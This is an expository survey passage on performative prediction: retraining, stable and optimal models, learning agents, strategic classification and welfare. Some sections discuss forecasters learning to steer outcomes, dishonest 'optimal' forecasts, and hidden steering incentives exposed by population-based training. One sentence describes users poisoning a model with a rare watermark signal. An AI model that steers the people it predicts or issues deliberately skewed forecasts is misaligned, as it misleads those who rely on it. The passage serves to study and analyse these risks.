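Two papers would both prefer that each publish 0.4. But if they did, either could switch to 0.333, which would lower its own loss to 0.1667 and raise its rival's to 0.1767. This temptation is separate from the single modeller's. It remains even if the coin reacts at once and the papers know it, because a paper that steers the coin bears the whole loss of accuracy but shares the benefit with its rival. To reach 0.4, the papers would have to commit to each other as well as to the public.

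One paper might also commit to a forecast before its rival does. If the rival sees that forecast before replying, the first paper publishes 0.329 and the rival publishes 0.322. Their losses are 0.1731 and 0.1724, so the leader gains almost nothing here by moving first, and the follower gains more. Narang and colleagues assume that every modeller can see what the others deploy, reasoning that people couldn't react to a model that wasn't public.

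Yan and Cao, in *Decentralized Noncooperative Games with Coupled Decision-Dependent Distributions*, give what they believe is the first general bound on the distance between the two equilibria. The bound depends on how strongly each modeller affects its own data. If modellers affected only one another's data, the bound would be zero, and the equilibria would coincide however strongly people reacted. In their simulations of competing producers and of a ride-sharing market, the distance grew as people reacted more strongly but stayed small.

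## Which solution does a learning procedure reach?

A modeller rarely knows the distribution map. She has data from the models she has already deployed, and a procedure that turns those data into the next model. The procedure can lead her to the stable model if it scores all the candidates on the same data, or to the optimal one if it scores each candidate on the data that candidate would produce. To score a candidate on its own data, she has to deploy it or predict what data it would produce.

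### When does retraining converge?

Let G(θ) be the model φ that minimises L(θ, φ). Each round of retraining replaces θ with G(θ), so the process can settle only where G(θ) = θ, which makes θ a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if ε < γ/β. Here ε is again the map's sensitivity, γ the curvature of the loss, and β a limit on how much the learning slope changes when a data point or the model moves by one unit. The idea of the proof is to follow two models through one round:

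1. If θ and θ′ are a distance d apart, the data they induce are at most εd apart.
2. On the data from θ, the learning slope at G(θ) is zero. On the data from θ′, the slope at that same model is therefore at most βεd.
3. The slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, so the minimum on the data from θ′, which is G(θ′), is at most βεd/γ away from G(θ).

Each round therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the procedure converges to the same model from every starting point. For the biased coin the factor is 0.25, which is why each refit closed three quarters of the remaining distance.

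In the museum example, a forecast of θ visitors leads to an average attendance of 300 − 0.5θ, so the factor is 0.5. If the museum first forecasts 300 and then always publishes the last average, its next forecasts will be 150, 225, 187.5 and 206.25, approaching 200. If visitors reacted twice as strongly, so that attendance was 300 − θ, forecasts starting at 100 would alternate between 100 and 200 forever.

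Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of their conditions is missing. In one counterexample, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the loss is proportional to yθ, and the outcome y is a small positive multiple of the deployed θ. Zero is the only stable model. But deploying 1 makes y slightly positive, so the best model is then −1, and deploying −1 makes the best model 1. Retraining jumps between these extremes however weakly y responds to the model, because the loss has no curvature.

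Retraining can converge to a bad result. The investor whose trades move the price by 0.8θ meets the convergence condition, since her factor is 0.8. If she starts with 10 units, retraining reduces her holding to 8, then 6.4, then 5.12, and so on toward zero, which is her worst position.

When there are several stable models, the starting point determines which one retraining finds. Suppose the newspaper in the bank-run example always publishes the probability that resulted from its last forecast. Its forecasts approach 10% if the first is below 60%, and 90% if the first is above 60%. A forecast of 60% also meets the definition of stable, but after even the slightest error the forecasts move away from it, because near 60% a change of one percentage point in the forecast changes the resulting probability by 1.225 points.

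A modeller can also take a small step down the learning slope each round instead of refitting completely. This procedure, repeated gradient descent, also settles only at stable models, but it sometimes converges where full refits have difficulty. The lender with a stable weight of 1 refits to 2/(1 + θ²). Starting from 0.835, full refits give 1.178, 0.837, 1.176 and 0.840, overshooting 1 by almost as much each time. Steps of a tenth of the learning slope give 0.952, 0.989 and 0.998. Treutlein and Hudson explain the difference for probability forecasts in a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum. Near an accurate forecast, full refits converge if the slope of the reaction f there is between −1 and 1, while small enough steps need only a slope below 1.

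### Why ordinary training ignores the reaction

Suppose a model publishes a forecast p and the outcome Y is 0 or 1. Training software computes the slope of the squared error (Y − p)² with respect to p, which is 2(p − Y), and adjusts the model accordingly. The software treats Y as a fixed number, although Y may have depended on p. The average of this slope over outcomes is the learning slope, 2(p − f(p)), which does not include the steering slope.

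Training on recorded outcomes therefore has the same effect as the stop-gradient described earlier, without anyone adding one. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a system trained on historical data might also learn to reason this way, since none of its training forecasts could influence the past. They caution that a trained system may pursue some other objective when it makes new predictions.

Regret compares a learner's total loss with that of the best alternative, and the same distinction gives the term two meanings. Treutlein and Hudson score the alternatives on the outcomes that followed the learner's own forecasts, so a learner with low regret is accurate. Jagadeesan and colleagues score each alternative on the outcomes it would have produced, so only a learner close to the optimal model has low regret. A modeller who publishes the stable coin forecast forever has no regret in the first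 sense, but in the second her regret grows by 0.0089 every round.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that if a learner's average regret in the first sense is small, a random draw from the models it has deployed is nearly stable, even if retraining never settles and however abruptly people react. For example, the traffic app had no stable forecast, and full refits make it alternate between 0% and 100%. Small gradient steps instead raise the forecast after every jam and lower it after every clear day, so it hovers around 50%, and no single forecast would have done much better on the pooled data.

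### What it takes to find the optimal model

To include the steering slope, a modeller needs to know how her model changes the data. She can learn this by estimating the distribution map, comparing nearby deployments, or searching more widely.

The lender can estimate the map from a few deployments if it knows the map's form. Suppose it knows that applicants lower their feature by some unknown multiple of the weight. It deploys weights of 1 and 0.5 and sees average features of −1 and −0.5, so the multiple must be 1. It can then minimise (2 − θ)² + θ⁴ and find the optimal weight of 0.835 without having deployed it. Jagadeesan and colleagues study location families, in which the distribution shifts by a linear function of the model's parameters without changing shape. Their algorithm learns the shift while keeping total regret to roughly the square root of the number of deployments. But if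 applicants respond differently to low weights than to high ones, the lender will have minimised the wrong function.

A learner can estimate the whole slope of L(θ, θ), including the steering part, without such a formula by comparing the performative risks of two nearby deployments, but the estimate is noisy. For the coin, raising the model from 0.267 to 0.277 lowers the loss by only 0.0013. The squared error of a single toss has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so it takes about 250,000 tosses under each model for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Comparing models further apart takes fewer tosses but gives a cruder estimate of the slope.

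Following the slope can also lead to a solution that isn't optimal if L(θ, θ) isn't convex. In the bank-run example, a newspaper that starts at 60% or 90% and follows the full slope ends at the optimal forecast of 100%, where the loss is 0.054. One that starts at 10% moves down to about 3% and stops there with a loss of 0.078, because any small change in the forecast would raise the loss.

Bandit methods search more widely. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the one it chose. The simplest bandit method records the loss of each deployed model and uses a limit on the steepness of L(θ, θ) to infer how good nearby models could be. Jagadeesan and colleagues improve on this by also using the data that the modeller sees after each deployment. After deploying θ, she can compute L(θ, φ) for every φ. The performative risk of φ differs from L(θ,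 φ) by at most L_zε times the distance between θ and φ, where L_z limits how much a data point's movement can change the loss.

For the coin, L_zε is 0.25. Suppose the modeller has deployed the stable model and the model 0.4, each for long enough that she can ignore sampling error. She can then rule out every model below 0.060, between 0.224 and 0.310, or above 0.450, because the lowest loss it could have is above the 0.17 she gets from 0.4. The simplest approach has to allow for a steepness of 2.25, so the same two deployments rule out only models within 0.004 of the stable one.

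This search doesn't need a convex risk, but it can need many deployments. Up to constants and logarithms, it is guaranteed to come within δ of the lowest risk after (L_zε)ᵏ/δᵏ⁺² deployments, where k is at most the number of parameters and is smaller when few models are close to the best. With L_zε = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, that is 250 deployments for k = 1 and about a million for k = 10. A lender that changes its model once a week would take almost five years to make 250 deployments.

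### Agents that learn the value of each act

Many reinforcement learning agents keep a running estimate of the reward from each act and mostly take the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that if such an agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, one that uses only acts that are best given that the agent follows that policy. They assume that the agent's choices become greedy over time and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. An agent that converged to a policy with an inferior act would eventually estimate that act's value correctly and stop taking it.

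In Newcomb's problem, the agent can therefore settle only on two-boxing. If it mostly one-boxes and occasionally takes both boxes, it learns that two-boxing yields a reward 5 higher, so it two-boxes more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, but this lowers the reward of both acts equally, so two-boxing still looks better by 5. Bell and colleagues point out an exception for agents that stop exploring. An agent that has always one-boxed may never discover the extra 5, so it can keep the better policy.

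An agent may also never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, but an ε-greedy agent, which is a common type, takes the act it rates highest except for a small share of random exploration. Death waits in the city the agent prefers, so the agent's estimate for that city falls until it prefers the other, and then Death waits there instead. With 1% exploration, the agent survives about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin toss.

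Softmax agents can mix more evenly. They are more likely to choose acts with higher estimates, and a "temperature" that falls over time controls how random their choices are. Bell and colleagues tested them on the variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, using at least 20,000 runs for each cooling schedule. If the temperature fell slowly enough, the agents reliably learned to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which is both the ratifiable policy and the best one. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which softmax agents drift away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they get close to it, and proved that the agents' policies almost surely never converge.

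In another experiment, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses with the same probabilities as the agent. The agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In five runs with each type of agent, neither type converged. The ε-greedy agents cycled through the three acts, with each cycle longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture that convergence is impossible here but haven't proved it.

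The ε-greedy agents benefited from this failure, because the only ratifiable policy plays each act a third of the time and earns −3 on average. When an agent almost always plays rock, its opponent does the same, so nearly every round is a draw. With the experiment's 1% exploration, an agent earns about −0.09 a round during such a phase.

### Does it help to learn the policy directly?

A policy-gradient learner draws acts at random, sees the rewards, and makes the acts that did well more likely, without needing to estimate the value of each act. Treutlein and Hudson note that a forecaster trained this way would aim for the optimal forecast. If it prints 100% and depositors react to that number, the score includes their reaction. The same is true of a learner that estimates an average score for every possible forecast.

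This doesn't carry over to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor responds to the agent's probabilities instead of the act it draws. Bell and colleagues leave policy gradients to future work, but the direction of the average update is easy to calculate. For any probability p of one-boxing, one-boxing earns 5 less than two-boxing on average, so the learner estimates the benefit of raising p as −5. All the rewards came from a predictor responding to the same p, so the estimate leaves out the gain of 10 from a changed prediction, and the agent learns to take both boxes.

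Each procedure therefore includes only the reaction to whatever it compares:

| What the learner compares | World reacts to the act (a printed forecast) | World reacts to the probabilities (Newcomb's predictor) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates scored on recorded outcomes | Stable | Ratifiable |
| Rewards of single acts, by estimated values or policy gradients | Optimal | Ratifiable |
| Rewards of whole policies | Optimal | Optimal |

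The entries give the solution that each learner aims for, and some learners will stop at a local optimum or never settle.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) builds an agent that compares whole policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world. When such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it keeps a set of possible worlds and picks the policy whose lowest expected reward across those worlds is highest.

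In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, the transparent box holds 1, and the predictor has accuracy α. An agent that always one-boxes earns 10α on average, and one that always two-boxes earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so one-boxing earns more when α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it.

But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. It also had only one possible world, which reduces the worst-case rule to ordinary expected reward. The result comes from ranking policies, so any agent that ranked them with the same information would have made the same choices.

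Aryal and colleagues tested the worst-case rule separately, on two levers that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In a risky world, pulling the better lever sometimes loses 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a greedy Bayesian agent that believed only 1% were had a median regret of 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A greedy Bayesian agent with the correct belief did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct belief. The levers' rewards don't depend on the agent's policy, so the experiment provides evidence about caution but not about how an agent should deal with predictors.

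### When training rewards steering by accident

A developer can also end up comparing whole policies without meaning to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a learner doesn't act on it. The incentive to steer the data is hidden under ordinary training, but they showed that changing the training method can reveal it even if the loss function stays the same.

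In the first test, a learner forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so the accurate forecast for each is 0. If it forecasts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance in the next round. Such a forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but removes the other number's variance from the error in the next, so it lowers the total error if that variance is large enough. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by not exploiting this effect.

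Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth and randomly changes settings such as the step size. With this addition, learners often failed the test. A learner that happens to forecast above 0.5 soon gets easier data, scores better and is copied, even though no gradient step optimized for that result.

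In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its designers want it to maximize only its reward in the present round, so it should defect, because cooperating improves only the next round. Population-based training again led some agents to cooperate, and Q-learning, a standard method for learning the values of acts, sometimes did too. The theorem of Bell and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it describes where an agent can settle once its estimates are accurate, and they may still be inaccurate when a finite run ends.

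Krueger and colleagues tried to counter the problem by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner made its data easier, another would get the benefit. This worked in both tests but not in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Because they designed these environments to make steering possible and rewarded, the results show that selection can reveal the incentive, but not how often this happens in real systems.

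### Policies that change their environment

In performative reinforcement learning, deploying a policy changes both the rewards and the transitions between states. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines stable and optimal policies for this setting. In its example, one stable policy always takes the same action, but a policy that takes the other action a quarter of the time earns a higher reward.

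Until recently, research in this area aimed mostly at stable policies. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, describe the earlier methods as forms of retraining and propose one that reaches the optimal policy. Their method estimates the full slope by comparing the rewards of slightly different deployed policies, then moves towards the policy with the largest estimated gain along that slope. They prove that it comes close to the optimal policy in a polynomial number of steps.

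The proof requires the environment to react smoothly, every policy to visit every situation often enough, and the bonus for randomness to be large compared with the strength of the reaction. Any policy at which the full slope is zero then maximises reward plus the bonus, so the method cannot stop at a worse local optimum. But if the environment reacts strongly, the bonus may have to be so large that such a policy earns much less actual reward.

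Mixtures of predictive models can provide stability without restrictions on the reaction. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, finds that mixtures of policies can provide only a weaker, local stability without such restrictions. The local test considers how a different policy would do only in the situations that the deployed policies already reach, so it can miss a policy that would do better by reaching others. Mandal constructs an environment in which some mixture passes the local test perfectly, but every mixture fails the full test by at least a fixed amount. His algorithm comes close to passing the full test if the deployed policy has only a limited effect on how situations follow one another.

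### How hard is each solution to compute?

When reactions are too strong for retraining to find a stable model, there is probably no other fast method that works in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ = εβ/γ, the factor from the convergence proof, is just above 1.

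PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though the proof that one exists gives no quick way to find it. A typical example is finding the end of a path through an enormous network in which each point has at most one way in and one way out. A path that starts at a point with no way in must end somewhere else, but following it may take as many steps as the network has points. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for all of them. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is also PPAD-complete.

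The proof disguises other problems as retraining. Take any continuous map T that turns each allowed model into another, and suppose that deploying x produces the single data point

z = (1 − λ)x + λT(x).

With squared error, the best refit is z, so x is stable exactly when x = T(x). Finding such a fixed point is hard in general, so finding a stable model is too. A small λ brings ρ close to 1 without moving the fixed points, but the modeller then needs a more precise answer.

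The result depends on the precision required. Let τ be the largest error allowed, measured as the gain another model could offer, estimated from the current slope. The problem is already hard for ρ up to about 1 + τ/0.0147, which is 1.07 when τ = 0.001. If ρ exceeds 1 by a small enough amount relative to τ, fast methods still exist. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without any unproven assumption about PPAD, that if a procedure learns only by deploying models and refitting them, the number of refits it needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

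These are worst cases with many parameters. If the museum's attendance were 300 − 1.2θ, then ρ would be 1.2 and retraining would make θ swing ever more widely. But anyone who knew the formula could solve θ = 300 − 1.2θ and publish 136.

Optimal models can be hard to find even when reactions are weak. Perdomo and colleagues show that for ρ below 1, where retraining quickly finds the stable model, L(θ, θ) can still curve downward, as it did for the investor. Moritz Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that finding the optimal rule in strategic classification is NP-hard, and computer scientists generally consider NP-hard problems harder than those in PPAD. Anagnostides and colleagues add that it is probably hard to find even a rule that can't be improved by changing the label of one type of applicant. They leave open how hard it is to find a stable rule in standard strategic classification, but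 suspect that it may be easier than in their general problem.

In the small table games at the start, the leader's best commitment was easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium because she could mix her actions in any proportion. But a lender that must accept or reject each type of applicant has 2ⁿ possible rules for n types, or more than a billion for 30 types.

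## Which solution is better for the people affected?

The optimal model minimizes the modeller's own loss, which usually leaves out the effects on everyone else. A default costs the lender money, but as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, it also impoverishes the borrower, and the lender's loss includes only the money. Sometimes a lower loss means a worse outcome for the people affected. Schools across Wisconsin use a model that predicts which pupils will drop out. If its warnings help some of the flagged pupils stay in school, its predictions about them turn out wrong. Its loss would be lower if the warnings led those pupils to drop out.

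### What minimising the loss does to outcomes

*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev et al., 2025) examines how a modeller who minimises performative risk affects forecasts and outcomes. In one example, a company estimates the share of patients its drug cures. The estimate affects the cure rate, because patients who expect a drug to work tend to do better.

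They measure every rate by its distance from 50%. Let s be the cure rate if estimates had no influence, and θ the published estimate. The actual cure rate is then

p = αθ + (1 − |α|)s,

where α is the strength of the reaction. It is positive if the outcome moves towards the forecast and negative if it moves away. Tsoy and colleagues track two effects. The bias, θ − p, is the amount by which the forecast misstates the outcome. The mean shift, p − s, is the distance the outcome has moved from where it would have been without any influence.

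When the loss is squared error, the optimal forecast is θ = (1 − |α|)s/(1 − 2α), provided α is below ½ and the result is a valid probability. The table applies this formula to an outcome that would have had a probability of 70%.

| Reaction | Model | Forecast | Outcome | Bias (points) | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the forecast (α = 0.25) | Stable | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| | Optimal | 80% | 72.5% | +7.5 | +2.5 |
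| Away from it (α = −0.25) | Stable | 62% | 62% | 0 | −8 |
| | Optimal | 60% | 62.5% | −2.5 | −7.5 |

If the first two rows describe the drug, the optimal forecast leads to a few more cures, but it also exaggerates how well the drug works, which makes it harder for patients to find the best drug on the market. For a drug that would have cured only 30% of patients, the optimal forecast is 20%, which lowers the cure rate to 27.5%. The modeller gains equally in both cases, because her loss falls when the outcome moves away from 50% in either direction.

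The last two rows could describe a traffic service that forecasts the chance that road A will be the less busy of two roads. Drivers switch to whichever road the service predicts will be less busy, so both forecasts even out the traffic, the stable one slightly more.

Larger values of α lead to more extreme forecasts. For the drug that would have cured 70%, the optimal forecast reaches 100% at α = 0.375, although the drug then cures only 81%. A weak influence can also build up over time. When α is only 0.1, the optimal single forecast is 72.5%, which raises the cure rate by a quarter of a point. But suppose each period's cure rate also affects the next, with a weight of 0.8 before the forecast's influence, and the modeller gives each period 0.9 times the weight of the one before. The formulas of Tsoy and colleagues then lead to a forecast of about 86% and a cure rate of about 76%. If the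 modeller instead publishes the last observed rate each period, both the forecast and the cure rate stay at 70%.

Frequent updates can also send traffic back and forth between the roads. This happens when drivers react strongly and the traffic service changes its forecast before they have adapted to the last one, because the loss-minimising forecasts then swing between extremes.

These results assume a yes-or-no outcome and a linear reaction. Tsoy and colleagues expect them to hold approximately for other weak reactions, since a smooth reaction is close to linear over a short range.

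### The case for stable forecasts

People can plan around a stable forecast because it matches what happens. They can plan around an optimal forecast only if they know how far to correct it. The optimal forecast for the coin, for example, was 90% when the true probability was 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues treat this difference as a matter of honesty, calling a forecast honest if it equals the probability that the forecaster expects once she has published it.

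They also worry about forecasters who can choose among several accurate forecasts. With two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the optimal forecast nearly accurate. But if several forecasts are accurate, every such rule favours either the highest or the lowest. In the bank-run example, the forecaster would pick a number close to 10% or 90% depending on the scoring formula, regardless of whether the bank would survive.

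Retraining removes this incentive, because each new forecast only has to fit the outcomes that the last one produced. Oesterheld and colleagues say that an AI system trained this way "could be safer", since its predictions are honest and it doesn't select among accurate forecasts to serve any goal, but they describe their own view of safety as simplistic. Ideally, they say, a very capable system would not consider its influence on the world, or would at least choose good accurate forecasts over bad ones. As one precaution, they suggest using such a system only for questions with a single accurate forecast that is also desirable. The argument also depends on the training working as intended, and hidden incentives can return when the training method changes.

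A forecaster with no goal of its own can still do a lot of harm. If the newspaper's first forecast is above 60%, retraining moves it to 90%, and the bank will probably fail. The newspaper forecasts honestly and nobody chose the result, but a first forecast below 60% would probably have saved the bank.

### Accurate forecasts of general defection

Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2024) show in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* that retraining can make such a result very likely. They study a game in which a group avoids a disaster only if enough members pay towards preventing it.

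Suppose ten farmers need a flood defence, which they can build only if at least five of them contribute £20 each. Without it, there is a 40% chance of a flood that would cost each farmer £100. A forecaster publishes a prediction of which farmers will contribute, and all ten farmers believe it. A farmer who expects exactly four others to contribute will contribute too, because her £20 removes an expected loss of £40. If she expects any other number to contribute, her £20 would make no difference, so she keeps it.

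After each round, the forecaster publishes a new list that matches what the farmers just did.

| Farmers on the first list | Contributors in round 1 | Contributors from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 to 10 | 0 | 0 |

When the list has four names, the six farmers who aren't on it each see four contributors and decide to join them. The next list has those six names, so each farmer concludes that the defence will be built without her contribution, and nobody pays.

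Only one of the eleven possible starting numbers leads to a lasting defence. If each were equally likely, the farmers would end up without a defence 10 times out of 11, and a group of 100 that needed 50 contributors would end up without one 100 times out of 101. Góis and colleagues prove that for a broad range of random starting forecasts, the probability of general defection approaches 1 as the group grows, and that in a group of N members it differs from 1 by an amount of order 1/N.

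Searching for the optimal model wouldn't solve this problem. An empty list is perfectly accurate once nobody contributes, so it has a loss of zero, the same as the list of five. Both lists are stable and optimal, even though the farmers are £300 better off in total with the list of five.

Sometimes no accurate forecast leads to a good outcome. For example, suppose three neighbours live in a row. Each has a group made up of himself and whoever lives next door, and a group succeeds if at least two thirds of its members contribute money. The groups of the two end neighbours have two members each and need both to contribute. The middle neighbour's group has three members and needs two, so he can keep his money if both end neighbours contribute. The only accurate forecast is that nobody contributes. A forecaster could get all three to contribute by announcing that one of the end neighbours won't,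 because the middle neighbour would then think his contribution was needed, but the forecast would be wrong about that end neighbour.

A forecaster who repeats this trick loses people's trust. When Góis and colleagues let trust depend on past accuracy, they found cases in which the forecaster that helps the group most alternates between using up trust and rebuilding it. They also trained neural networks to make forecasts for simulated networks of 20 people. Training for accuracy led to very little cooperation unless the threshold for success was low, while training for the group's success led to more cooperation but less accurate forecasts.

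The simulated people are more calculating than most real ones, since they contribute only when they think their own contribution is likely enough to be decisive, so the chance of ending in general defection could be quite different in a real group. But one case in which a good and a bad outcome are equally predictable is enough for the example of the two lists.

### Learning from people and steering them

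Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering also matters for the people being predicted, because a video platform can either learn what its viewers like or steer them by changing what they watch to suit its own objective.

A small change in a model's design can lead it to steer people. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes classifiers that take a possible prediction as one of their inputs, so they can estimate what would happen after each prediction, and a decision rule then picks which one to issue. With a rule designed for accuracy, the models scored perfectly on cases where ordinary ones had struggled, because they could issue self-fulfilling predictions. The paper warns that another decision rule could steer people towards quite different results.

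Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of how far a firm can steer people, which they call performative power. To calculate it, an investigator lists the changes that the firm could make to its algorithm. For each change, she compares every person's data with what they would have been after the change, and averages the distances over the population. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages:

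P = max over changes f of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u),

where z(u) is the data of person u as things stand and z_f(u) is the same person's data if the firm makes change f.

Under suitable conditions, if a firm fits its model to existing data, its performative risk exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times its performative power, P. A firm with no performative power therefore gains nothing by steering and can only learn. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a company too small to affect market prices. In a simple model of competition, a monopoly has the most performative power, two firms with interchangeable services have none, and personalised predictions increase a firm's power.

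The effect of any single change gives a lower bound on a firm's power, so showing that a firm is powerful doesn't require testing every possible change. In one experiment, a browser extension rearranged search results, and consistently ranking the top result lower diverted up to 66% of its traffic. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this to estimate Google's power over a rival shopping site. They suppose that 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, that 70% of those arrive while the site is in one of the top two positions, and that the effect is a fifth smaller in second place. Applying the smaller effect to both positions gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, so Google could influence about 30% of the site's search traffic. The shares are illustrative, but an antitrust investigator could replace them with real ones.

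Users can also steer a firm. If a small group adds the same rare signal, such as a hidden watermark in videos, to its data, the firm's model may learn to associate that signal with whatever label the group wants. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result in which a group that makes up 1% of users succeeds at least 99% of the time if the signal occurs in only one in 10,000 ordinary cases.

Performative power measures how much a firm can influence people, but not whether that influence is good or bad. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that a powerful firm can steer people towards whatever is most profitable, but that the same effects can also serve social aims.

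### The cost to honest applicants

A lender that anticipates gaming raises its threshold to protect itself, and applicants who would have repaid anyway bear some of the cost. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this cost as the "social burden", the average amount that a person who deserves acceptance would have to spend to get it.

Suppose applicants' probabilities of repaying are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lender wants to accept those above 0.5. Applicants can make their probability look higher, but this lowers their utility by 5 per unit of increase. Being accepted raises their utility by 1, so they will inflate their apparent probability by up to 0.2 if that gets them over the threshold.

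| Threshold | Lowest true probability accepted | Share classified correctly | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 71% | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 74% | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.57 |

The optimal threshold, 0.7, completely cancels the effect of gaming but nearly triples the burden. An applicant whose true probability is 0.6 would have qualified under the first rule without gaming, but now has to spend 0.5 on looking better than she is. A threshold of 0.6 gives the lender three quarters of the gain in accuracy for less than half of the extra burden.

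Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off is general when it takes more effort to imitate better applicants and none to look worse. Any threshold more accurate than the one a lender would use if nobody gamed the rule also has a higher burden. The Nash solutions in their model form a range whose upper end is the Stackelberg threshold. In this example, the range runs from 0.6 to 0.7. At 0.6, the applicants who have just reached the threshold have an average true probability of 0.5, so the lender is willing to accept them. At 0.7, nobody is left between 0.5 and 0.7, so the lender has no reason to lower the threshold. The Stackelberg threshold has the highest burden in the range, and Milli and colleagues count this as an argument for choosing a different Nash solution instead.

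The burden can also fall unevenly. If one group's costs are κ times another's and the groups are otherwise alike, the gap between their burdens is κ − 1 times the lower-cost group's burden, so it grows whenever the threshold rises. A higher threshold can also widen the gap when the groups have the same costs but start with different features. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Milli and colleagues assumed that each extra point costs everyone the same and found that a higher threshold always widened the gap between the two groups' burdens.

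Equalizing selection rates can still leave one group with a higher burden. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) tested several classifiers on a standard dataset, assuming that some groups find it harder than others to change their features. An unconstrained classifier selected African-American people less often than white people and placed a higher burden on them. A classifier with nearly equal selection rates still left a gap in burden, while one designed to limit that gap almost eliminated it.

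Neither study measured what people spend on improving their features. Milli and colleagues also assume that applicants know the rule and respond perfectly to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that this assumption leads to the highest social burden within a broad class of assumptions about how people respond. They also report that the optimal rule is less strict when the model assumes noisier responses. A lender that relied on the perfect-response model might therefore burden honest applicants more than it needs to for accurate predictions.

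### Choosing by welfare

A modeller could instead choose the model whose outcome is best for the people affected. This needs a measure of how good each outcome is for them, which neither of the other two solutions requires.

| Choice of model | What the modeller needs to know |
|---|---|
| Stable | The data that the deployed model produces |
| Optimal | How the data would change under other models |
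| Best for welfare | How the data would change under other models, and how good each result is for people |

Retraining can't find the third kind of model. Welfare depends on what people do and what happens to them, so once the data are fixed, every model has the same welfare score. The learning slope is therefore zero everywhere, and the modeller can use only the steering slope to decide how to change the model. Góis and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulations by giving the forecaster the rule people used to make decisions, which a real forecaster would have to estimate.

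Welfare is harder to measure, because someone has to decide whose interests count and by how much. Asking people how much they would benefit doesn't settle this, since they may exaggerate. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) deals with a narrow version of the problem, in which people benefit from accurate predictions about themselves but a classifier can't be accurate for everyone. Its method first runs an auction in which people reveal how much accuracy is worth to them, then trains the classifier to maximise the total benefit. The people in the training stage pay, and later users benefit for free. The method doesn't cover benefits from changing the outcomes being predicted.

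Choosing by welfare can also favour dishonest forecasts. In the bank-run example, a forecast of about 1% is best for the bank, but it leads to an 8.1% chance of a run. The honest forecast of 10% is almost as good for depositors and far better than the honest forecast of 90%. A newspaper could therefore get nearly all of the benefit by publishing whichever accurate forecast gives the best welfare. The three neighbours don't have this option. Góis and colleagues say that deliberately publishing a wrong prediction is not ethical, yet training their forecasters for welfare increased cooperation at the expense of accuracy.

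Góis and colleagues relate the choice to a debate in philosophy, using two terms from Khosrowi (2023). On the "mitigation" view, a forecaster should look for stable, accurate predictions. On the "appraisal" view, an evaluation should also count a forecast's effects, such as deaths that a pandemic forecast helped to prevent. Critics of appraisal object that it brings moral judgements into the choice of a model, such as how to weigh public health against individual freedom. Góis and colleagues reply that mitigation may reflect moral judgements too, and that it does harm in their game. It is hard to call a forecaster neutral if it settles on the empty list when an equally accurate list of five was available.

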